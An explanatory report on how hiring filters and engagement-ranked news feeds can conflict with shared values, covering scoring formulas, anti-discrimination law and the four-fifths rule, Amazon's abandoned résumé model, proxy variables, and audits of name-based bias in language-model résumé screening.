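# How hiring algorithms and news feeds come into conflict with shared human values

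## How selection and ranking systems work, and what "shared values" means here

A hiring algorithm is software that scores job applicants so that an employer can decide whom to interview and whom to reject. A feed-ranking algorithm scores posts on a social network, and the company shows each user the highest-scoring posts first. Companies use both mainly because of volume. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that over 90% of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants. The job openings in the study drew about 2,400 applications each on average, too many to read by hand. Social networks likewise carry far more posts than any user will scroll through.

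Critics say that both kinds of software do well at something a computer can count and badly at something people care about. They say hiring software shuts people out because of race, sex, age or disability, which are called *protected characteristics* because the law forbids discrimination based on them. They criticize feeds for incivility and for the hours that children spend scrolling. Defenders answer that human recruiters are biased too, and that nobody forces users to click. Judging a particular case takes some knowledge of how the software scores applicants or posts, and some agreement on what would count as a conflict with "shared values".

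### How a hiring filter scores an applicant

A typical filter starts from records of people and outcomes. Each person has *features* (years of experience, words on a résumé, answers to a test) and a *label*, which is the recorded outcome that the model has to predict, such as "was hired". A learning program searches for the combination of features that best separates people with the label from people without it. For a new applicant, the finished model then returns

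score = P(label = 1 | applicant's features),

the estimated probability that someone with these features has the label. The employer or the vendor picks a cut-off, and applicants below it will probably never reach a human reader.

Bommasani and colleagues describe how one vendor, pymetrics, screens job applicants. Applicants play 12 or 16 short online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model on game records from at least 50 people who currently hold the job and from random people in its own database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1. Pymetrics labels applicants who score above 0.5 "recommend" and those below it "do not recommend", although some clients see coloured bands or five tiers instead.

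The label in this design records whether someone works for the employer now, not how well they do the job. An employer can narrow this gap by choosing its best staff as the examples, which is its main influence over the model. But the score still estimates how closely an applicant resembles those people. Bommasani and colleagues did not test whether resemblance in the games predicts performance at work.

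A model without race and sex among its features can still get information about them from other features, called *proxy variables*. For instance, a gap in employment is correlated with sex because women more often leave work for a time to raise children.

### How a feed scores a post

A feed has many labels where a hiring filter usually has one. The company keeps logs of what users did with earlier posts (clicked, liked, replied, shared, kept watching) and trains models to predict each action. When a user opens the app, the system gathers candidate posts, estimates the probability of every action for every post, and adds the estimates up with weights:

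score = Σ w_k · P(action k | user, post).

It then sorts the posts by score. Ordering posts by the predicted chance of such actions is usually called *engagement-based ranking*. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) says that this kind of linear weighting is common in industry. According to the paper, modern feeds optimise for more than engagement alone, but the feed of Twitter (now X) mostly optimises for it.

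The weights matter as much as the predictions. In an invented example, a like has weight 1 and a reply has weight 10. For a friend's photo, the user has a 10% chance of liking and a 1% chance of replying, so the score is 0.10 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.20. For a sneering remark about a politician, the chances are 4% and 3%, so the score is 0.04 + 10 × 0.03 = 0.34. The remark ranks higher, though the user is less than half as likely to like it. If the weight of a reply is cut to 1, the scores become 0.11 and 0.07, and the photo ranks higher, though neither the user nor the posts have changed. Facebook changed its weights in 2018 to reward "meaningful social interactions".

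### Proxy objectives, and why the top of the list disappoints

An employer wants people who will do the job well, and a user presumably wants time on the app to be worth it. The formulas instead contain a *proxy objective*, a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of what its designers or users care about. Proxies are unavoidable, and a decent one is useful. But a proxy that is accurate on average can be less accurate among the highest scorers, which are the ones the system selects.

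Suppose an employer tests nine applicants. Three would be worth 7 points to the employer, three would be worth 5 and three would be worth 3. In each group, the test overrates one person by 3 points, rates one correctly and underrates one by 3.

| Rank by score | Score | True worth | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 7 | +3 |
| 2 | 8 | 5 | +3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | +3 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
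| 6 | 4 | 7 | −3 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 5 | −3 |
| 9 | 0 | 3 | −3 |

The errors cancel over the whole pool, so the average score and average worth are both 5. The employer hires the top three, whose average score is 8.3 and average worth is 6.3. They are better than a random selection would be on average, but the test overstates their worth by an average of 2 points. A high score reflects both merit and lucky error, so choosing the highest scores selects for both. The employer also rejects an applicant worth 7, who ranks sixth.

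More generally, suppose the score is true worth plus an independent error that averages zero, and both worth and error follow bell curves. Then the expected worth of an item with score s is m + r(s − m), where m is the average and r is the variance of worth divided by the sum of the two variances. If worth and error vary equally, r is one half, so an item's expected worth is only half as far above the average as its score. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The higher the score, the more points the expected worth falls short of it.

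Random error is less serious because it affects all applicants equally over many openings. Suppose instead that the three overrated applicants share a hobby with the current staff and the three underrated ones have a gap in employment. The two groups are equally able (7, 5 and 3 in each), but the top three includes two people with the hobby and nobody with the gap. In a feed, the equivalent of the hobby might be provocation, or anything else that raises clicks beyond what a post is worth to its reader. Ranking by the proxy then repeatedly selects for that property.

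### The legal yardstick

So a system can drift from what people care about. Judging whether an outcome conflicts with *shared* values requires an outside standard. Four are in common use: anti-discrimination law, what people say they want for themselves, inventories of human values, and opinion surveys.

The law gives the most precise answers. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US statute on discrimination at work, allows two kinds of claim. The law firm Duane Morris' *EEOC Rescinds Its Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance In 2-1 Vote* (2026) illustrates them with criminal records. An employer commits *disparate treatment* by treating comparable records differently according to the applicant's race. An employer with one policy for everyone may still be liable for *disparate impact*, even without a bad motive, if the policy disproportionately excludes a group and is not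 "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".

A check for adverse impact compares *selection rates*, the share of each group's applicants who get through. The *impact ratio* is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. Under the *four-fifths rule* in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths, or 80%, as evidence of adverse impact. The rule is a guideline for identifying possible adverse impact and does not settle a case.

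Say that 120 men and 90 women apply for a job, and the filter passes 60 men and 27 women. The selection rates are 50% and 30%, the impact ratio is 30 ÷ 50 = 0.6, and 0.6 is below 0.8. Because small groups produce lopsided rates by chance, Bommasani and colleagues also require statistical significance. They divide the difference between the two rates by its standard error,

z = |s₁ − s₂| ÷ √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ),

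where s₁ and s₂ are the selection rates, n₁ and n₂ the numbers of applicants, and p the selection rate of both groups together. They look for a z of at least 1.96. Here z is about 2.9. With 12 men and 10 women, of whom 6 and 3 get through, the ratio is still 0.6 but z is only about 0.95, and the gap could easily be luck.

The impact ratio can also miss important differences between groups. If a filter passes 95% of one group and 80% of another, the ratio is 0.84 and raises no flag, although the second group's rejection rate is four times the first's. If the pass rates are 50% and 45% in two groups of 10,000 people each, the z-score is about 7, so the difference is almost certainly not due to chance, but the ratio is 0.9, well above the rule's threshold.

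New York City uses the same calculation. Its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (2023) adopted rules for automated hiring tools that require a bias audit to compute selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, and to report impact ratios. The calculation's future at the federal level is uncertain. On 16 October 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, sent the White House a final rule to withdraw the interpretive parts of the guidelines, according to the National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026). Those parts probably include the guidance on identifying adverse impact. The agency's agenda projected that the rule would take effect in January 2027. Private applicants could still sue, because liability for disparate impact comes from Title VII itself.

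A legal test can establish that a tool harms a protected group by a stated margin and without adequate justification. It does not cover an applicant whom every employer rejects for reasons unrelated to a protected characteristic, and it largely leaves out whether a feed is civil. It also changes with governments, which makes it harder to treat as a record of a society's shared values.

### What people say they want

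Asking users about their own feeds gives a closer measure of what each person values. Researchers can show people posts and ask which they would like to see more of, or let them set controls, then compare their choices with what the platform serves. A wide gap is fairly direct evidence that the proxy doesn't capture something the user cares about. For this reason, researchers have compared X's "For You" feed with what its users say they want.

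Asking people what they want has known weaknesses. People describe the reader they would like to be. Their answers also depend on the question, and Jahanbakhsh and colleagues point out that what users want in a feed may differ from the values they hold. Someone who values achievement, for example, may not want to read about other people's promotions. A user's satisfaction is also a poor measure of harm to others, such as the target of a mocking post that its audience enjoyed. The method is of little use in hiring, because nearly every applicant would say they want to be selected.

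### Schwartz's inventory of values

Psychologists have tried to list what people value in general. The most widely used list comes from Shalom Schwartz, whose refined theory has 19 values in four groups. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues adopted it for social media because it covers a broad range of values and represents the trade-offs between them.

| Group | Values |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | independent thought; independent action; stimulation (excitement and novelty); hedonism (pleasure) |
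| Self-enhancement | achievement; dominance (influence over others); resources (wealth); face (public image) |
| Conservation | personal security; societal security; tradition; conformity to rules; interpersonal conformity (not upsetting others); humility |
| Self-transcendence | caring; dependability; universal concern (equality and justice for all); preservation of nature; tolerance |

Schwartz arranges the values in a circle. Neighbouring values share a motive, and values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Caring for others is opposite achievement and dominance, and openness to change is opposite conservation. The theory claims that people everywhere recognise these values as motives, though they rank them differently.

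Jahanbakhsh and colleagues had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, rate how strongly a post expresses each value on the list, on a scale from 0 to 6. Across 4,562 posts, its ratings differed from the human consensus by an average of 0.95 points, compared with 1.07 for a single human rater. The model was about as accurate as one person, but an error of about one point is not small on a seven-step scale.

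Such ratings can show which way a feed leans. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues argue that engagement-based feeds lean towards short-term individual values such as enjoyment and novelty. A lean alone doesn't show that a feed is wrong, because any ordering of posts favours some values over others. The ratings also pick up support for a value much better than hostility to it, since a post that attacks tolerance and a post about lunch can both get 0 for tolerance.

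### What surveys find about AI in hiring

Surveys can show how widely a population holds a view, and their broad findings on hiring are fairly stable. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a survey of 5,154 US adults from July and August 2026. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make final hiring decisions without human supervision, and 34% would let it assist. Respondents came close to a consensus on disclosure, with 76% wanting employers to say when AI evaluates workers or applicants and fewer than 6% disagreeing. They came from a non-random online panel, though the researchers set quotas and reweighted the results to match the population.

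An older and more detailed survey, Pew Research Center's *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers* (2023), complicates this. It found that 71% opposed letting AI make the final hiring decision, and 66% would not want to apply to an employer that used AI to help decide. But 47% thought AI would be better than humans at treating all applicants the same way, and only 15% thought it would be worse. Among those who saw racial bias in hiring as a problem, 53% thought more use of AI would improve matters and 13% thought it would make them worse. Black respondents who saw a problem were more doubtful, but more of them still expected improvement (47%) than the opposite (20%). People mostly feared losing the human side of the judgement, such as the ability to see potential in somebody who does not quite fit the job description.

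Views that AI does worse than people at hiring recommendations have hardly changed since 2023, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), even though ratings of AI improved for driving and medical advice. When YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 US adult citizens how much they trusted AI to make unbiased decisions, 32% answered a great deal or a fair amount, and 56% not much or not at all. This is compatible with Pew's 47%, because YouGov asked about AI in general and not how it compares with people, and someone who distrusts the software may distrust a recruiter more.

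A survey can support the claim that most Americans want a human to make the final decision, but it cannot show that a particular filter treated anyone unfairly. In 2023, about 61% of Pew Research Center's respondents had heard nothing at all about employers using AI to hire.

### When shared values pull against each other

Nearly everyone endorses equality at work, but it can mean applying the same rule to everybody (equal treatment) or having groups pass at similar rates (equal outcomes). When the groups' scores differ, using one cut-off for everybody may not produce similar pass rates.

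American law has dealt with this tension since *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The employer in that case required a high-school diploma or a pass in an intelligence test. Black applicants and employees met these requirements less often, and neither requirement had much to do with job performance. The Supreme Court held that such barriers were illegal even if the employer meant well. Since 1991, a disparate-impact claim at trial has had three steps. The applicant first shows that a specific practice causes the disparity. The employer then shows that the practice is job related and necessary to the business. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by pointing to an equally effective alternative that does less harm.

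The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion addressed to the EEOC, argues against this approach. It contends that nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, so an employer who fears liability for uneven results will manage the results by race. Its chief example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, gave a promotion exam on which white firefighters did better than others, then discarded the results for fear of a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court found that the department lacked a strong basis for that fear and had itself discriminated. The Office of Legal Counsel concludes that disparate impact should serve only to expose probable intentional discrimination, and that a practice needs only a rational business purpose to survive a legal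 challenge.

On that reading, few hiring filters would be at legal risk. But under the opinion, neutral-looking steps taken to alter racial balance count as intentional discrimination, which would include removing a feature from a model *because* it lowers one racial group's pass rate. The other side replies, essentially as in *Griggs*, that a rule can be identical for everyone and still keep capable people out for no good reason, and that nobody will notice unless someone looks at outcomes.

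The opinion states the executive branch's position and binds no court. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* calls the opinion "not an obituary" for the doctrine. It also reports that Kalpana Kotagal, the EEOC's only Democratic appointee, objected, citing the growing use of AI tools in employment decisions and the biases such tools can contain.

In news feeds, free choice can conflict with protection. Filtering out falsehoods protects people, and platforms commonly rank misinformation lower. But Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite research in which some users wanted unreliable posts removed entirely, while others wanted to see them so they could talk to relatives who believed them. Platforms have also treated posts by members of minority groups as hate speech when those posts quoted racist abuse to condemn it. The same rule can protect one reader and silence or misinform another.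 For children, the balance shifts toward protection, because most people accept limits on a child's choices that they would resent for themselves.

### The argument that clicks are choices

Perhaps engagement-based ranking already respects users' free choice. A user who asks for serious news but opens celebrity gossip has given the company two pieces of information about what she wants, and only the click took any of her time. Economists call her request a *stated preference* and her click a *revealed preference*, meaning one that behaviour is taken to show, and many trust the second kind more. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite several studies finding that users stay longer with engagement-ranked feeds than with *chronological feeds*, which show posts from followed accounts with the newest first. Replacing clicks with a better objective also requires somebody to decide what is better. Platforms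 are already accused of censorship and of enforcing their rules unevenly, so the worry about giving them that power is serious.

A click picks one item from those the ranking has already put on the screen. It doesn't necessarily mean the user wants a feed of similar items. Some users do try to shape their feeds this way. Studies that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite describe people who like other posts in the hope that unwanted ones will show up less. Such a like is a poor guide to what the person enjoys, but it looks the same in the logs as a sincere one. The argument is strongest when a user has real alternatives and the consequences fall on that user alone.

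Hiring rarely meets those conditions. A model that learns from past hires follows the employer's revealed preferences, and the applicants affected by the result had no part in them.

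## Amazon's abandoned résumé-scoring model

Starting in 2014, a team at Amazon's engineering office in Edinburgh built software to read job applicants' résumés and rate them from one to five stars, much as shoppers rate products. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. Jeffrey Dastin's Reuters report, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), first made the project public, and researchers who study hiring software still cite it.

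### What Reuters reported

Five people familiar with the project told Dastin anonymously that the team built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and trained each one to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. Amazon had received these résumés over ten years, mostly from men. One source described the goal as an engine that would take in 100 résumés and return the five people to hire.

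By 2015 Amazon had realised that its ratings of candidates for software developer and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges, which the sources did not name. They gave little weight to skills that most IT applicants listed, and raised the score for verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

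Amazon edited the programs to treat "women's" and the two colleges neutrally, but the sources said the models might still sort applicants in some other discriminatory way. Executives eventually lost hope in the project, both because of the bias and because the models often recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs, with results that looked almost random. Amazon might therefore have abandoned the project even if the models had treated women fairly.

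It is unclear how much the tool affected anyone. According to the sources, recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon told Reuters that its recruiters had never evaluated candidates with the tool. It gave no further details and did not deny that recruiters had seen the recommendations.

That statement, the only on-record evidence from the company, concerns the tool's use. Everything about how the models worked comes from the anonymous sources. Dastin cited no internal document, gave no figure for how many points the models deducted for the word "women's", and identified no applicant who lost a job because of it. The five sources' accounts are decent evidence that the bias existed but reveal little about its size.

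### How a model repeats past selections

A simple résumé model gives each term a weight and adds up the weights of the terms it finds:

log-odds of selection = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is 1 if the résumé contains the term and 0 if not, and each b is the term's weight. During training, the program predicts which past applicants the employer selected and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. If recruiters used to pass over résumés that mentioned women's clubs, a negative weight on "women's" makes the predictions more accurate. The hiring record does not include the recruiters' reasons, so prejudice and sound judgement affect the weights in the same way. An employer who follows the scores will again select fewer women, and those decisions become training data for the next version.

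A shortage of women among past applicants cannot by itself produce the negative weight on "women's". Suppose 900 men and 100 women applied and recruiters selected 10% of each. If résumés that mention women's clubs did as well as the rest, the best weight for the word is about zero. The weight turns negative if recruiters selected women at a lower rate. It can also turn negative by chance, which is a real risk when a model weighs 50,000 terms and learns from perhaps a few hundred past hires. A model that instead scores résumés by their similarity to past ones will penalise whatever is rare among them, even if every past decision was fair.

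Accounts differ on how Amazon's tool worked. *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (Parasurama and Sedoc, 2021) describes a model that learned from hiring records that men were more likely to get the job. In *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, a commentary for the American Civil Liberties Union, Goodman describes a search for résumés that resembled past ones, which she says was "virtually guaranteed" to reproduce the existing workforce. Dastin's report is compatible with either account.

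### Why deleting the sex field is not enough

According to Parasurama and Sedoc, Amazon's models had no explicit information about sex. A hypothetical example shows why that offers so little protection against bias. From 100 men and 100 equally able women, past recruiters selected 40 men and 20 women. A model with a sex field would estimate a 40% chance of selection for men and 20% for women. The field is then deleted, but a certain style of wording appears on 90 of the women's résumés and 10 of the men's. The recruiters ignored the wording, so within each sex they selected people at the same rate with or without it.

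| Wording | Women | Men | Selected | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 90 | 10 | 18 + 4 = 22 | 22% |
| Absent | 10 | 90 | 2 + 36 = 38 | 38% |

The estimates for the two kinds of résumé are still 16 points apart, compared with 20 when the model had the sex field. The average score is 23.6% for women and 36.4% for men, so nearly two-thirds of the gap between the sexes remains. The disparity grows if the employer uses a cut-off. Interviewing everyone who scores above 30% lets through 90 men and 10 women, an impact ratio of 0.11, compared with 0.5 for the recruiters. Real models use many more features, so men's and women's scores would overlap more and the result would be less extreme.

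Most phrases reveal less about an applicant's sex than this one, but combining weak clues gives a more accurate guess. If three independent clues each point to the right sex 80% of the time, a majority vote among them is right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896).

Parasurama and Sedoc measured how much résumés reveal about an applicant's gender. From 709,000 résumés sent to eight American IT firms, they matched 174,000 men with 174,000 women who had similar degrees, experience and skills, then trained models to tell the two groups apart. They scored each model by its chance of correctly identifying the woman's résumé when given one from a man and one from a woman. Guessing would score 0.5. A simple model based on word counts scored 0.85 on the complete résumés and 0.75 after the researchers removed names, hobbies and words such as "waitress". BigBird, a more sophisticated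 language model, scored 0.82 on the same stripped résumés.

The researchers had to remove the 40,000 most predictive features to bring BigBird's score down to 0.54, close to guessing. They could lower it to about 0.7 before a separate screening model became worse at predicting which applicants received callbacks. Even these figures may be too optimistic, because the researchers did not retrain BigBird after each deletion, and a retrained model might have used other clues.

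Deleting explicit signs of gender helps somewhat. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) trained models to predict people's occupations from 397,340 online biographies. The models recognised men and women at different rates within an occupation. Deleting first names and pronouns narrowed these gaps without reducing overall accuracy, but large gaps remained, and women still tended to fare worse in occupations with fewer women. This can make an existing imbalance worse. If 20 of 100 surgeons are women and a model recognises 60% of the women and 70% of the men, it finds 12 women and 56 men, so women's share falls from 20% to under 18%. De-Arteaga and colleagues compare deletion to the curtain at a blind orchestra audition, which hides the candidate but not the sound of their shoes.

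How much leaks also depends on the characteristic. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) anonymised German résumés generated by language models and neutralised the gendered wording. It was still easy to recover gender but hard to recover ethnicity. *Fachkraft* ("skilled worker") was among the most useful terms for recovering gender.

### Biased labels and missing outcomes

A model with no sex field can still treat women differently through proxy variables. Whether it scores them lower depends on the training records, which can have two kinds of fault.

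A *biased label* treats a past decision as a measure of merit. Training on more records of the same kind only makes the model copy those decisions more precisely. The bias is also hard to measure, because employers rarely have a fair score for comparison. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) trained models on gender-biased scores and checked the results against unbiased ones. Both sets of scores were available because the 24,000 résumé profiles were synthetic.

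The other fault is a *narrow sample*. An employer never finds out how rejected applicants would have done, so even if its labels are accurate, it has none for most applicants, especially the kinds it seldom picks. Say a firm has interviewed 1,000 people with a familiar background and hired 10% of them. It has also interviewed ten with an unusual background and hired none. If the unusual applicants were just as good, ten interviews would still produce no hires about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). A model that scores applicants by these hiring rates stops recommending such people, so the firm never holds the interviews that would correct the mistake.

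The faults can also combine when developers fill a gap in the data with a biased label. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) say in *Hiring as Exploration* that developers commonly record every applicant who got no interview as a failure.

### A model that explores

Li and colleagues tested a remedy for the narrow sample. They had records of 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The company's recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants on their résumés. The researchers trained two models on applications from 2016 and 2017 to predict whether an interviewed applicant would receive and accept an offer, rather than whether a résumé screener would select the applicant. They then used each model to select applicants from 2018 and early 2019 for the same number of interviews as the recruiters had granted.

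The standard model ranked applicants by their estimated chance of getting the job. The exploring model added a bonus for uncertainty:

score = estimated chance + 1.96 × √((x − x̄)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − x̄)).

Here x is the applicant's profile, x̄ is the average profile, and V summarizes the variation among past examples. The bonus is larger for profiles that differ from the average, especially in ways that were rare among past examples.

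The exploring model ranks people roughly by the optimistic end of the margin of error. Suppose two applicants each have an estimated 10% chance of being hired if interviewed, one based on 1,000 past interviews with similar people and the other on ten. The optimistic ends are about 12% and 29%, so the second applicant, who has the more unusual profile, gets the interview. If the hiring rate is still 10% after 100 such interviews, the 29% falls to 16%, so the advantage fades unless the results are good.

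| | Recruiters | Standard model | Exploring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of those selected | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women's share of those selected | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Share who would be hired (estimated for the models) | 10% | 32% | 27% |

Black and Hispanic applicants made up about 13% of the pool. The two models started from the same data, but these applicants' share of the standard model's selections was only a third of their share of the pool, while their share of the exploring model's selections was nearly twice their share of the pool. The exploring model was not instructed to increase diversity. Its objective gave weight to learning about unfamiliar applicants, which lowered the estimated hiring rate by about five percentage points. Both models also selected more women than the recruiters did, so training on past outcomes does not always produce Amazon's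 result.

Li and colleagues tried two other policies. When they deleted race, ethnicity and sex from the exploring model, the Black and Hispanic share of the applicants it selected fell from 24% to 14%, still above the recruiters' share. But an employer who keeps those fields risks a claim of disparate treatment. The researchers also gave the standard model a quota that matched the applicant pool, and its estimated hiring rate fell to about 10%. The quota applied to each batch of 100 applicants, so the model had to select about one Black or Hispanic applicant per batch, regardless of the candidates' strength.

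Nobody used these models to make real interview decisions. When a model chose someone the recruiters had rejected, Li and colleagues inferred the outcome from similar applicants who did get interviews. That inference fails if recruiters saw something important in the résumés that the data lacked. Li and colleagues could check for this because the company assigned applicants to screeners at random. Applicants who got past strict screeners did no better than those who got past lenient ones, so the recruiters probably had no such insight.

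A narrower test was limited to borderline applicants, who got an interview only because they had a lenient screener. Those with high exploring scores got the job 8.5% of the time, compared with 6.3% for those with low scores. The difference is in the expected direction but small relative to its margin of error.

Exploration also does not correct a biased label. If prejudiced interviewers turn down good candidates, the exploring model will count them as failures and recommend fewer people like them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their label depends on managers' discretion. They had job-performance ratings for only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data, too few to build a reliable model of performance.

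### Whether software improves on recruiters

Defenders of hiring software can reasonably argue that the alternative, a recruiter, may be worse. In Li and colleagues' data, the recruiters' preferences among interviewed applicants had no positive relationship with who got the job. The researchers also cite a study in which recruiters spent a median of 31 seconds on a résumé. A company can also test a model on thousands of résumés and adjust it, which is much harder to do with a recruiter's intuition.

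Evidence from Denmark is less favourable to software. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied nearly 59,000 vacancies at Jobindex, the country's largest job portal. They judged fairness by whether equally qualified men and women had the same chance of selection. Recruiters who searched the CV database by hand produced fairer lists than the recommendation software. The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the software's suggestions first and then searched for more candidates. The recruiters chose when to consult the software, so differences between the jobs may explain part of the result. The database also hid candidates' names, photos and gender, which may have made these recruiters fairer than most.

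Amazon has since returned to automated screening. *Why Is Amazon Encouraging Recruiters to Resign?* (2022), published by the recruiting trade site ERE, described a leaked memo about a system called Automated Applicant Evaluation. In an undated statement, Amazon says that for some roles it uses machine learning to advance applicants without waiting for a recruiter to review their résumés, and that recruiters review the rest. A low score therefore does not mean automatic rejection, though applicants who have to wait for a recruiter may still be at a disadvantage. Amazon also says successful candidates tend to be more diverse when it uses the tool, but gives no figures.

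## Language models that read résumés

Amazon's team needed ten years of résumés to train its models. An employer can now skip that step by giving a general-purpose language model, such as one of those behind ChatGPT, a job description and a résumé and asking whether to interview the applicant. Business secrecy makes it hard to get reliable figures on how many employers do this, but Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, suspect that many smaller companies and government agencies use such models without adapting them.

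### Screening without a hiring record

A language model's developer first trains it to predict the next word in an enormous collection of writing. From this text, the model learns what various jobs involve and how people write about men, women and ethnic groups. In *post-training*, the developer adjusts the model to follow instructions and avoid objectionable answers. Neither stage uses the employer's hiring records or data on how well its staff work.

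A language model answers "yes" to a résumé when "yes" is roughly the most likely next word after the instructions, the job description and the résumé. If the employer asks for a score out of 100 and the model gives 80, that does not mean any outcome has an 80% chance of happening.

An employer's past prejudice can't enter such a model through the employer's hiring records, which is an improvement on Amazon's method. But the employer can't inspect the text the model was trained on, and any bias in the model may affect applicants to every employer that uses it.

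The employer still decides what to ask the model. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) compares six forms of answer: a yes or no, a rating from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two résumés, and a ranking of four.

### How human employers respond to names

The best evidence on human bias comes from *correspondence audits*, experiments that send employers matched applications differing in one signal, such as the name. In one of the largest, Kline, Rose and Walters sent 83,643 fictitious applications to 11,114 entry-level jobs at 108 large companies (*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, 2022). Most jobs received four pairs of applications, each pair with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively white name. The researchers assigned schools, work histories and other details at random.

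Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. The gap of 2.1 percentage points is far too large to be due to chance in a sample this size. The impact ratio is about 0.92, which is above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8.

Companies varied widely around this average. A fifth of them accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost, and Kline and colleagues identified, with high confidence, 23 companies that discriminated. Some companies favoured men and others favoured women, which left no gap between the sexes on average. Gaps were much smaller at companies that contacted applicants from a central office, which gives some support to the view that standard procedures reduce bias.

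### The same test on fourteen models

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) repeated this audit with language models in place of employers. The researchers created four pairs of candidates for each of 6,006 real job postings, or 24,024 pairs in total. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and only their names differed. Each of 14 models was told to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone screening for one candidate at a time.

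Most pairs contribute nothing to the gap, because the model gives both candidates the same answer. The gap comes from *discordant pairs*, in which the answers differ. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, accepted only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443. If B is the number of pairs in which it accepted both, the difference between the acceptance rates is

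(B + 953)/24,024 − (B + 443)/24,024 = 510/24,024 = 2.12%.

The gap is very unlikely to be luck. If neither group of names had an advantage, each would be favored in about 698 of the 1,396 discordant pairs, with a standard deviation of about 19. One group was favored in 953, which is more than 13 standard deviations above that.

In the table below, a positive gap favours white or male names and a negative gap favours Black or female names. A dagger marks gaps that are not statistically significant at the 5% level. The "yes" rates and discordant pairs come from the race test.

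| Model | "Yes" rate | Race gap (points) | Discordant pairs | Sex gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 | 5.8% | +1.92 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | −0.14† | 7.4% | +0.11† |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | −0.16† | 11.7% | −0.68 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | −0.16† | 3.7% | −0.53 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | −0.35† | 9.5% | −5.80 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 40% | −0.37 | 8.1% | −0.03† |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 58% | −0.40 | 6.9% | not reported |
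| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | −0.61 | 3.8% | −1.85 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | −0.67 | 2.3% | −0.18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70 | 4.1% | −0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | −1.04 | 9.2% | −2.12 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | −1.04 | 5.6% | −0.63 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 | 5.9% | −0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | −3.01 | 15.2% | −0.84 |

GPT-3.5-turbo's gap is almost identical to the 2.1-point gap Kline and colleagues found among employers. Gao and colleagues call it larger than the human gap because they compare it with 1.6 points, a figure they attribute to the same audit after adjustment for employer and occupation. The two gaps also occur at very different acceptance rates. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91% of candidates, so a two-point gap means it rejected Black-named candidates about a quarter more often than white-named ones.

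All 13 models from 2024 onwards either showed no significant racial gap or favoured Black names. The results for Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The pattern for sex is similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men, while ten of the twelve newer models with results favoured women and two showed no significant gap. Most of these gaps are small, but Claude 3 Haiku accepted about 28% of women and 22% of men, an impact ratio of about 0.79 and the only one in the study below four-fifths.

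Names may have affected individual answers even where the gap was near zero. GPT-5.4-mini gave different answers in 7.4% of pairs, more than GPT-3.5-turbo did, but the differences went in both directions and nearly cancelled out. When GPT-oss-120b gave at least one candidate in a pair a "yes", it gave the other a "no" roughly 60% of the time. Some of this may be random variation between runs. Gao and colleagues used settings that should make each answer repeatable, but Roy and colleagues used the same setting and still ran each test 20 times to allow for variation. Whatever the cause, an applicant who gets a "no" in such a pair has lost an interview for a reason unrelated to the job.

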